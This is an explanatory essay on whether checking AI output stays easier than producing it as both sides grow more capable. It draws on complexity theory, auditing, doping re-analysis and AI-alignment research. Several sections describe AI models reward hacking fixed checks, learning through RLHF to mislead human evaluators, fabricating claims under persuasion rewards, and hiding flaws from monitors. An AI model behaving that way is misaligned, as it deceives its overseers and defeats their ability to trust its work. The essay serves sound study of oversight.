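# Which domains favor the checker as producers and checkers grow more capable

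## What it means for a domain to favor the checker

The balance between producing and checking matters wherever one party makes something and another must find out whether it is sound, as auditors, journal referees, code reviewers and virus analysts do. It has become important in AI safety because AI systems now write proofs, programs and reports faster than people can read them, and other AI systems do a growing share of the reading. If checking keeps its advantage as both sides improve, people can keep relying on work they could not have done themselves. Otherwise, they will accept flawed or deceptive work without noticing.

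An employee comes back from a trip and files an expense claim for an $84 dinner, with the receipt attached, and a clerk in the accounts department pays it or queries it. The claim is the *artifact*. The employee is the *producer*, the person or AI system that makes the artifact, honestly or not. The clerk is the *checker*, the person, AI system or program that must decide whether the artifact is sound. In other domains, the artifact may be a proof, a code change, a factual statement, a file or a message.

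The expense claim may be correct, contain a typing mistake such as 84 for 48, or rest on a forged receipt. Forgery has become easier. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reported that AI had quickly become the most common way to fake a receipt, replacing templates from disreputable websites. The employer can also use AI to check claims, so both sides become more capable at the same time.

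The company's expense rules are the *specification*, the written statement of what the artifact must do or prove. Part of the clerk's work is an *exact check*, a mechanical test whose verdict follows from fixed rules, such as whether the items on the receipt add up to $84. The clerk must use judgment to decide whether a dinner for six served a business purpose. Technical domains divide in the same way. In formal mathematics, the *kernel* of a proof assistant, a small program, accepts or rejects every proof by fixed rules, but no comparable program exists for judging the merits of an essay. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI models where no exact check exists, concludes that selecting outputs by an approximate judgment raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing about any one of them. An exact check does give a guarantee, but only about what the specification covers,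 so a claim for a dinner that never took place can still obey every expense rule.

### Two senses of "easier to check"

"Easier" often means that checking an artifact takes less time, money or computation than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples ranging from tasks that are easier to check than to do to tasks that are harder to check. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only one pass over the grid to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. For AI agents that search the web for answers, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measures effort in tool calls, which are the searches and other actions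 an agent carries out.

The checker's advantage is that it doesn't have to search for a solution. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that any checker can become a producer by trying candidates until one passes. The P versus NP question in complexity theory is whether some cleverer method could always avoid that search.

Preparation can reduce the work left for the checker. As Wei notes, anyone can mark a competition problem with an answer key, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading code line by line. Somebody had to write the key and the tests, so a fair account spreads that work over all the artifacts they are used to check. Repeated checking adds to the total work of verification, because an author puts an argument together once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026)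 treats this imbalance as a problem for the whole scientific record. If a paper takes 200 hours to write and five to check, forty careful readers will together spend as much time checking it as it took to write.

The other sense of "easier" concerns reliability, and a quick check can be unreliable. In genetics, for example, an open reading frame is a stretch of DNA that a cell could translate into protein without running into a stop signal partway. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), some candidates pass several quick checks and fail only under a longer scan, so the quick checks alone would wrongly accept them. Wei likewise lists speed and low noise as separate properties of a task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post, rejects the idea that "hard to verify" names a single kind of task. A commenter on the post expects AI to take over tasks that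 are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds.

A *false accept* is a flawed artifact that the checker passes. Most checkers pass fewer of them when they have more time, so comparing false accepts between two domains or two years means little unless checking time is the same. The same tradeoff exists within a single system. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyzes a system where a weak check settles the clear cases and hands the ambiguous ones to a strong check that uses more resources. An accounts department does much the same when software approves a $6 train ticket and a person reviews a dinner expense. The saving depends on whether the weak check's scores are decisive and well calibrated.

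### Recall, precision and the base rate

A *false alarm* is a sound artifact that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound artifacts it flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes this rate as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm A when there is no intrusion I. *Recall* is the share of flawed artifacts that the checker catches, so at 90% recall, one flawed artifact in ten becomes a false accept. *Precision* is the share of flagged artifacts that are actually flawed.

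Recall and precision can differ widely. If 10 of 1,000 artifacts are bad, a checker with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate catches 9 of them but also flags about 20 of the 990 sound ones, so its precision is about 31%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| All | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

Fewer than a third of the flags are right. If *b* is the share of artifacts that are bad (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

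precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

which here comes to 0.009 / 0.0288, or 31%. Perfect recall would lift that only to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would lift it to 82%. So would a different supply of artifacts, near enough: if 100 of the 1,000 were bad, the same checker with the same error rates would raise 90 correct flags against 18 false ones, a precision of 83%.

Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security in 2000. He argued that an intrusion detection system needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field is still unclear about how low the false-alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000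 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 people, the test flags about 100 healthy ones, so even if it never misses a case, about 99% of positive results are wrong. People tend to focus on the 1% and forget the base rate of one in 10,000, a mistake called the "base-rate fallacy".

Plain accuracy is no better guide when flaws are rare. A clerk who pays all 1,000 claims without reading them makes the right decision 990 times, while the checker in the table makes it about 979 times.

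Reducing a checker's false alarms usually lets more flawed artifacts through. In the extreme case, a checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because it doesn't separate flawed artifacts from sound ones. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* recommends accepting the extra alarms and having human analysts sift them, which is sensible where a miss means a break-in. The analysts' hours should then be counted as part of the effort of checking.

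### Three comparisons that studies mix

The *capability gap* is how much the producer's general capability exceeds the checker's. Published experiments set it in different ways, and their results answer different questions.

Some studies use the same model as producer and checker, so that the capability gap is zero. In one part of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, three models each mark the steps of their own solutions. For each solution, the benchmark compares the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged accurately, using human annotators' verdicts as the truth. This directly tests whether checking is easier than producing for a given model. However, a model that approved every step without looking would get the same score for marking as for solving, so only the margin by which the marking score exceeds the solving score is evidence of an ability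 to check.

Other experiments hold the checker fixed and test it against increasingly strong producers, much as a clerk trained in 2020 faces each new year's forgeries. The gap in capability widens by design, so recall should fall, and how quickly it falls indicates how long an old checker stays useful. The fall is weak evidence that the domain favors producers, because newer checkers may have kept pace.

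A weaker checker may also get help from tools. The clerk can call the restaurant, and a less capable model can run a test suite, search the web or have a kernel check a proof. Success is then due to the checker and the tool together, and it carries over only to domains where a comparable tool exists and the producer cannot tamper with it.

Tests of checkers can be arranged in a grid with a row for each level of checker and a column for each level of producer. Testing one model in both roles fills a cell on the diagonal, and testing a fixed checker against different producers fills a row. Testing a weaker checker with tools fills a cell off the diagonal, with an aid that the other cells lack. The effect of growth on both sides shows up only along the diagonal, or along a line parallel to it if the producer keeps a steady lead, so a single cell can't show it. Measurements at today's level can't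 distinguish a domain where recall would rise from 90% to 95% with the next generation of models from one where it would drop from 90% to 70%.

Even a trend can mislead if it tracks only one metric. Suppose a producer improves from 100 bad artifacts per 1,000 to 20, and the checker's recall falls from 90% to 70% because the remaining flaws are subtler. False accepts fall from 10 to 6, so users of the artifacts are better off. But the checker now catches a smaller share of flaws, and with a constant 2% false-alarm rate, its precision falls from 83% to 42%.

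### Honest error and deliberate concealment

That example assumed that the flaws in the producer's work are mistakes, which become rarer as the producer grows more skilled. Deceptions may not become rarer, because how often the producer deceives depends on the producer's goals.

Auditors have long worked with this distinction. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, distinguishes fraud from error only by whether the act behind the misstatement was intentional (*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, 2025). Yet the board rates the risk of missing fraud as higher than the risk of missing error, and warns auditors that procedures that find error may not find fraud. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which issues the British version of the standards, explains that fraud may involve schemes designed to hide it, such as forgery, deliberate gaps in the records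 or lies to the auditor. Collusion can also make false evidence look persuasive.

A clerk who adds up the items on a receipt can catch honest mistakes, because they occur regardless of what the clerk checks. The same check misses a forged receipt, because the forger made sure the total was right. Recall measured on honest errors is an average over the flaws that happen to occur. If that recall is 90%, a producer who wants to deceive has every reason to look for the 10% of flaws that the checker misses. If the producer can find them dependably, recall against this producer may be close to zero, even though the checker hasn't changed.

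Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts two computers. Murphy's computer has random faults. Satan's computer, a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, contains an intelligent adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. A checker facing such an adversary must be right about every artifact the adversary could submit. For some properties of programs, such as whether a program halts, no checker can be right about every program.

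How far a result about honest mistakes also applies to deception depends on the check. A wrong sudoku grid breaks the rules even if the error is deliberate, so an exact check works as well against deception as against honest mistakes, provided that its rules cover everything that matters. A judgment based on appearances doesn't give this protection. The producer's access also matters. The IAASB considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by employees, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls that the audit depends on.

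*Reward hacking* falls between error and deceit. It occurs when an AI system scores well on a check during training without doing the task the check was meant to measure. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. But training favors whatever passes, so the remaining flaws collect where the check can't detect them, much as they would if someone had put them there deliberately.

### Who moves last

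Checkers can keep improving after an artifact is finished and can no longer change. Olympic anti-doping policy relies on this. Since the Athens Games of 2004, the Olympic authorities have stored athletes' samples to test them again when better methods arrive, and after Rio 2016 they extended the storage period from eight years to ten, according to the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The International Testing Agency (2022), which runs the program, re-analyzed 2,727 samples from London 2012 and established 73 violations. A test for long-lasting traces of anabolic steroids, developed after laboratories first examined the samples, revealed most of them. In a recent case, a sports tribunal disqualified wrestler Soslan Daurov's Rio results in September 2026 because of a sample he gave in August 2016, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision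 disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

This case is a column in the grid, where the producer stays fixed and the checkers improve. The checker has the advantage only if somebody keeps the artifact and pays to check it again, and only if a late verdict is still useful. Re-analysis of doping samples from the London Olympics led to the reallocation of 46 medals, but the rightful winners waited years for them. When the damage is immediate, as when a clerk pays a forged claim or a harmful program runs, a better check a year later mainly helps with punishment and deterrence.

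The producer moves last instead if the check stays fixed and the producer can resubmit after each rejection, using what it learns from each one to adapt. Many automated checks that give an immediate verdict work this way.

The evidence from each domain therefore has to show whether the share of flawed artifacts that get past the checker falls, stays level or rises as producers and checkers both grow more capable, with the cost per artifact and the false-alarm rate held at levels people would tolerate. It also has to show whether the result is the same when the producer is trying to hide the flaw.

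## The case that checking stays easier than producing

People who expect checking to stay easier than producing point out that many valuable tasks have solutions that are easier to recognize than to find. Checkers can also use the same AI models as producers, so whatever makes producers more capable makes checkers more capable too. Checkers should therefore keep pace, since they have equal ability and the easier job.

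Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out this view at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The essay describes a plan for AI systems to do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) while people evaluate the results. The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which Leike calls "a very general property that holds across many domains".

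### Factoring and the class NP

The most formal support for the principle comes from complexity theory, and factoring is a good example. To factor 8,633, a person can divide it by each prime number in turn, and will succeed on the twenty-fourth try, with 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes a single multiplication.

The difference grows with the length of the number. With a hundred times as much computing power, someone factoring by this method can handle numbers only about four digits longer, while someone checking by ordinary long multiplication can handle numbers about ten times as long. Faster factoring methods exist, but on ordinary computers the work they require still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. In a domain like this, giving both sides more computing power increases the checker's lead.

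*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For example, the factoring question "Does this number have a factor between 2 and *k*?" is in NP because the factor itself is the proof. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

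If they are right, some problems have answers that are always quick to check, although no method finds them quickly in every case. The belief implies less than people often take from it:

- Factoring may not be one of the hard problems. A fast factoring method could exist even if P differs from NP.
- The hardness concerns the worst cases. Typical cases may be easy, and a "quick" check may still take too long in practice.
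- Only a "yes" is sure to have a short proof. A single bug proves that a program is flawed, but the absence of bugs may have no short proof, and a checker usually wants to know that there are none.
- The asymmetry can also help the producer. Someone who multiplies two large primes and keeps them secret has done one multiplication and left everyone else with the search.

The checker would not necessarily be worse off if P turned out to equal NP. A practical method for solving every NP problem would also find any flaw that is quick to confirm once someone points it out. Checking would therefore become easier, although the checker would lose its advantage over the producer.

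Many everyday tasks fall outside this theory, which is one reason John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejects the general principle. A commenter on the post gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best fits one's long-term values. No amount of computing power would settle the choice, because nobody can write down a test for the right one. Formal proofs fit the theory much better. Leike suggests a theorem-proving system as an example of a fairly safe AI assistant, since a proof checker can test everything it produces. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, argues for keeping such checkers small.

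### Games, products, jobs and research

Leike finds the same pattern in ordinary life. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. If those assessments were no better than chance, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

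These examples vary in strength. A scoreboard is close to an exact check. The argument about employers shows only that their assessments carry some information, and they could still miss most bad work. For consumer products, Leike gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to check the contents, and low-quality products often flood the market.

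Academic research is the example closest to Leike's plan. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time.

NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree about 63% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviewers' 77% agreement is better than chance, but by less than it first appears. Agreement also doesn't count the errors that both committees missed, so it is a poor measure of recall. Leike accordingly limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference.

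Leike also argues that if nobody could recognize a good solution to the alignment problem, a person who found one couldn't convince anyone else to use it, and human researchers would be stuck too. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on another Leike essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), fears the opposite, that people accept informal arguments with hidden flaws too readily.

One commenter in the thread thinks recognizing a good encryption system is obviously easier than inventing one. The other guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognize good systems. This commenter adds that nobody can yet prove AES secure. People can use what they learned to judge later systems, but in a young field such as alignment research, somebody still has to do that learning first.

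Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, takes a more qualified view in the same thread. Christiano puts mathematics at one end, as the most obvious case where evaluating work is much easier than producing it. Evaluation is also much easier in physics and computer science, even without formally stated theorems. At the other end are domains that rest on complicated judgments, where searching for a clever argument contributes little. Christiano places alignment research somewhere in the middle and expects its branches to differ. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that human evaluation has a better record in biology, physics and computer science than in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles those sciences, where experiments help to correct mistakes.

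### Using the same models to check

Even if a task is easier to check than to do, an unaided person will eventually fall behind a much more capable producer. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposes giving the person an AI assistant about as capable as the producer. In Leike's example, a language model writes an entire code base with so many subtle bugs that no reviewer could find them all. A second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, so the reviewer only has to confirm the bug.

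*Recursive reward modeling* repeats this method. People first train assistants on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use those assistants to evaluate harder work, including the work of the next assistants. Leike acknowledges that people soon can't easily tell when to trust an assistant, because it is doing work they can't evaluate directly. The assistant may also know better than they do which of its tasks they can check.

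A checker that uses the same model as the producer is equally capable but not independent. Two copies of one model may have the same knowledge gaps, and an assistant that shares a deceptive producer's goals may keep quiet about a flaw. The reviewer can confirm a bug that the assistant reports, but if the assistant reports none, the code may be sound or the assistant may have missed something.

In the thread, Leike separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that unaided people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike considers this unlikely. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and Leike is optimistic about that. Rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, since more computing power can produce more proposals.

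Leike applies the same reasoning to a harder case, where the producer is right but can't explain why. An AI system might design an effective drug by predicting human biology in detail, without being able to justify the prediction. If a program depends on an unexplained hunch of this kind, Leike would have the checker reject the program, whether or not the hunch is correct. That prevents false accepts but causes false alarms, which could be a serious drawback because people would have to use a worse program or do the task themselves.

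The argument weakens further when the producer is trying to deceive the checker. Leike concedes that deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If a program might be malicious, the reviewer can't safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A commenter in the thread grants that fooling a checker is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but expects the balance to shift rapidly as evaluations get longer and equally well-informed critics join in.

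Ability also grows at different speeds in different domains. Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Producers should therefore improve fastest where checking is already good. Where the check only approximates quality, some of that improvement may be reward hacking.

### An early test with summaries

Saunders, Yeh, Leike and other OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Human labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

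Human writers had planted a flaw in some of the summaries. Labelers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid, so recall rose with little loss of precision.

Saunders and colleagues also had models of five levels of ability criticize their own and one another's summaries. More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their skill at criticizing rose faster. When models criticized their own flawed summaries, the more capable ones gave helpful critiques more often, as the optimistic view predicts. This trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition, and the researchers saw no strong reason to consider it fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, in which a model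 learns from rewards for its outputs.

A further experiment measured three abilities of the same model on one scale, the quality of the answer that results:

| Ability | How the answer is chosen |
|---|---|
| Generation (*G*) | The model writes one answer |
| Discrimination (*D*) | The model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw |
| Critique (*C*) | The model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a human judgment of how serious the criticisms are decides which answer to keep |

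If *D* exceeds *G*, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. If *C* exceeds *G*, its critiques help a person do so. If *D* exceeds *C*, the model detects flaws that it doesn't put into words. One version of the scale measures how often the kept answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. A random choice wins half the time, and a perfect choice among *N* answers wins at most 1 − 1/(2*N*) of the time, or 75% for two.

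Both *D* and *C* exceeded *G* wherever the models could do the task at all, as the view requires. On summaries, *D* exceeded *C* by a roughly constant amount as the models became more capable. *C* exceeded *D* on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Leike found the gap on summaries surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink in larger models. The summary results also depend on human judgments of quality, and the same study found that people overlook many flaws in summaries.

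The task was also easy, since labelers needed about ten minutes at most. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes such tasks as relatively simple compared with problems that require deep expertise. Its own collection covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and on some of its tests, experts still outperformed the best models of the time. OpenAI later applied the idea to code, first with a model called CriticGPT and then with an automated code reviewer.

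### What would refute the view

People who hold this view accept exceptions, so a few domains where checking is harder don't refute it. Leike gives the example of handwritten signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can easily make one.

Evidence that checking gets worse as producers and checkers improve would damage this case if it came from domains such as programming and research, where Leike wants to rely on checking. Leike's talk describes a suitable trial. Researchers take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in a copy and show each evaluator one version at random. Some evaluators work alone and others have AI assistance. The researchers must make sure that evaluators find the flaw itself rather than just signs of tampering, a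 difficulty another audience member raised.

Researchers could repeat this trial with each new generation of models as both producer and assistant, keeping the checking time and false-alarm rate fixed. Falling recall would contradict the view. If *D* exceeded *C* by more with each generation, that would undermine the case for using the same model to check, because the person would be getting less and less of what the model can detect.

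The timing of a decline would also matter. Leike expects recursive reward modeling to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely. A decline that began after that point would refute the general claim but leave the plan intact.

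## The case that producers get ahead of checkers

John Wentworth objects that the argument from NP relies on a selected set of problems. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P differs from NP, that doesn't show that checking is easier than producing for problems outside NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gives an example of such a problem.

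A producer can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, in one line. But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a checker could. A producer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way. Another checker might get it right, but the producer can use the same method to write a program that the second checker gets wrong.

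### Sending back whatever is unclear

A commenter under Wentworth's post replies that a checker doesn't have to judge every program. If it can't tell whether a program halts, it can reject the program and ask for a clearer one. For example, it could accept only programs without loops or recursion, which always halt. It could also demand a proof along with the artifact, just as someone given a number that is supposedly the product of two primes can ask for the primes.

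Website owners already do something similar. Another commenter points out that many sites don't let users post HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML. They accept only a simpler format such as Markdown. This causes many false alarms, since most of the HTML they reject would have done no damage.

This reply answers the halting example wherever the checker can set the terms and the work can take a form that is easy to check. It helps less when the checker is confident but wrong, because that checker doesn't send the work back. Wentworth expects a hostile producer to look for artifacts that fool both the person checking and their tools.

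The first commenter answers that somebody could still point out the trick. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and the commenter found that laypeople can recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone shows them. Wentworth counters that people would miss the really hard cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter proposes looking for milder cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in domains where an actual attack can settle the argument.

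That proposal is sensible, but it concerns flaws that somebody has already found. It doesn't help a checker who has to confirm that there are none. One commenter gives the example of checking that a plan contains no secret message. Some checkers also can't require producers to make their work easier to check. A virus analyst can't ask whoever wrote a suspicious file for a more readable version, and blocking every unfamiliar file would make a computer much less useful.

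### When the buyer doesn't know what to look for

Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, relies on everyday cases instead of computability. Wentworth suspects that most household goods have avoidable flaws the buyer never notices, so the manufacturer gains nothing by fixing them. People who delegate research to AI would be in the buyer's position if they didn't know which properties of the result mattered.

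In two of the essay thread's examples, the checker lacks information. In one, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part fails. When it fails, the worker who made one connector can't find out whether that connector was at fault. In the other, a reader of a biology paper can look for invented data or suspicious statistics but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. In a third example, a contractor delivers a large piece of C code. Formal verification could in principle prove that the code does what the buyer wants, but Wentworth expects that writing down what the buyer wants would take at least as much work as writing the code.

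These cases show that checking can be hard, but not always that it is harder than producing. A buyer who overlooks a flaw in a refrigerator, for example, couldn't have built a better one. A commenter adds that popular products mostly turn out to be cleverly designed when examined closely. The contractor's code best supports Wentworth's argument, because checking it exactly may take more effort than writing it.

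### The Qwen team's argument

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, applies the point about unstated wishes to AI training. It argues that AI agents now produce complex software easily and that checking it reliably has become the harder problem. The argument has two premises.

1. Every check is a proxy for what people want. Their wishes are incomplete, and they often can't state an expectation until something violates it. Someone who orders a booking website may not think to rule out double bookings until two customers arrive at the same hour.
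2. Training widens the difference between the proxy and the wish, because it rewards the producer for exploiting that difference.

The team concludes that no fixed check stays effective as the producer improves. Either the producer starts reward hacking, or the check saturates, so almost everything passes and it no longer separates better work from worse.

A good check would have to meet three requirements. *Scalability* means that it is cheap enough to run as often as training needs. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects what the user really wants. *Robustness* means that its verdicts hold up on unusual or hostile inputs and against a producer that keeps improving. According to the Qwen team, most existing checks meet only two:

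| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (small programs that test other programs) | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what people want | Relatively |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are broad judgments, and the table leaves out formal proofs. A proof kernel takes little compute to run, and it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it, so a formal proof meets all three requirements if the theorem states what people meant.

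The conclusion also covers only fixed checks, so it does not establish that producers get ahead in general. The team recommends improving checks continually, and in its software experiments, a monitor that it updated during training eliminated most of the successful reward hacking. Producers would pull ahead only if people repaired checks more slowly than models learn to exploit them during training.

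### Does training always widen the difference?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training against a fixed, imperfect check does harm. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The model is right *p*(1 − *q*) of the time, assuming the check never rejects a correct answer. Training raises *p*. If *p* goes from 60% to 80% while *q* goes from 10% to 20%, correct answers rise from 54% to 64%. If *q* goes to 40% instead, correct answers fall to 48%, even though the reward rises by the same amount.

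In general, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

*p* · (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) · (rate of change of *p*).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the check accepts more answers. Wrong answers that pass have some tendency to become more common, because training favors them more strongly as their share of the rewards grows. But learning to answer correctly can also lead the model to give fewer of them. Harm is therefore possible but not inevitable, so the second premise is too strong as stated.

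Moya and colleagues also proved a result that supports the pessimists. If a check accepts some wrong answers, the complete training record looks the same as it would if every accepted answer were right, so nobody can discover the false accepts from the check's verdicts alone. People need an outside source of truth, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers, to learn that the check needs replacing.

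*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between proxy and truth during training, which researchers can't do in most domains. Its test domain is a set of rules that allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute exactly which features decided each case. They trained a small language model to name those features for 150 steps against one of several flawed checks, while an exact check scored the same answers without influencing the training.

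One flawed check tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming extra features never causes an explanation to fail that test, and in one late explanation the model named eight features when only three mattered. With training against this check, its score finished at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact check instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. A check of only the final decision saturated almost immediately, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

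Other flawed checks, including a language model acting as judge, did no harm. They got the scores wrong but still ranked better explanations above worse ones. The damage from the first flawed check recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that training exploits a check when the check overrates something the model can learn to do. A stronger producer can learn to do more, so a flaw that was harmless with this small model might cause damage with a stronger one.

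### Training on human approval

When no exact check exists, developers often train models on human approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in vague, hard-to-supervise research tasks, approval does not indicate correctness, so systematic errors can go undetected. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how this training affects human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model using a second model's predictions of people's ratings.

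In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

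Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, false accepts rose steeply:

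| Task and reward | False accepts before RLHF | False accepts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The team also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work it had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the flawed programs that RLHF produced.

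The study became a standard example of ordinary training that teaches a model to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training was far from ordinary. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The model being trained therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding correct.

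Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again, accuracy was close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original team defended the limited information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't read everything either.

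The human measurements still show that people with a few minutes per item can become much worse at spotting a model's errors after it has trained on a poor proxy, but no longer that standard RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which models earned rewards only for changing a listener's belief. In one set of games against stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This is an extreme case, because the reward did not depend on accuracy at all.

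### What the view predicts

The pessimistic view predicts that the producer's advantage will be greatest where the check covers little of what people want, where the checker can't refuse unclear work, and where the producer has trained against the check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adds a fourth factor, the number of tools an AI agent can use. It proves from a set of axioms that an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, and that the uncovered part grows with the number of tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and twenty in 190, but the evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools.

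| Domain | Prediction if producers get ahead |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | The kernel keeps rejecting bad proofs, and errors move into the statement of the theorem |
| Proofs in ordinary language | Readers miss a growing share of errors, especially if the producer trained on their approval |
| Code | Pass rates on tests rise faster than the quality of the software |
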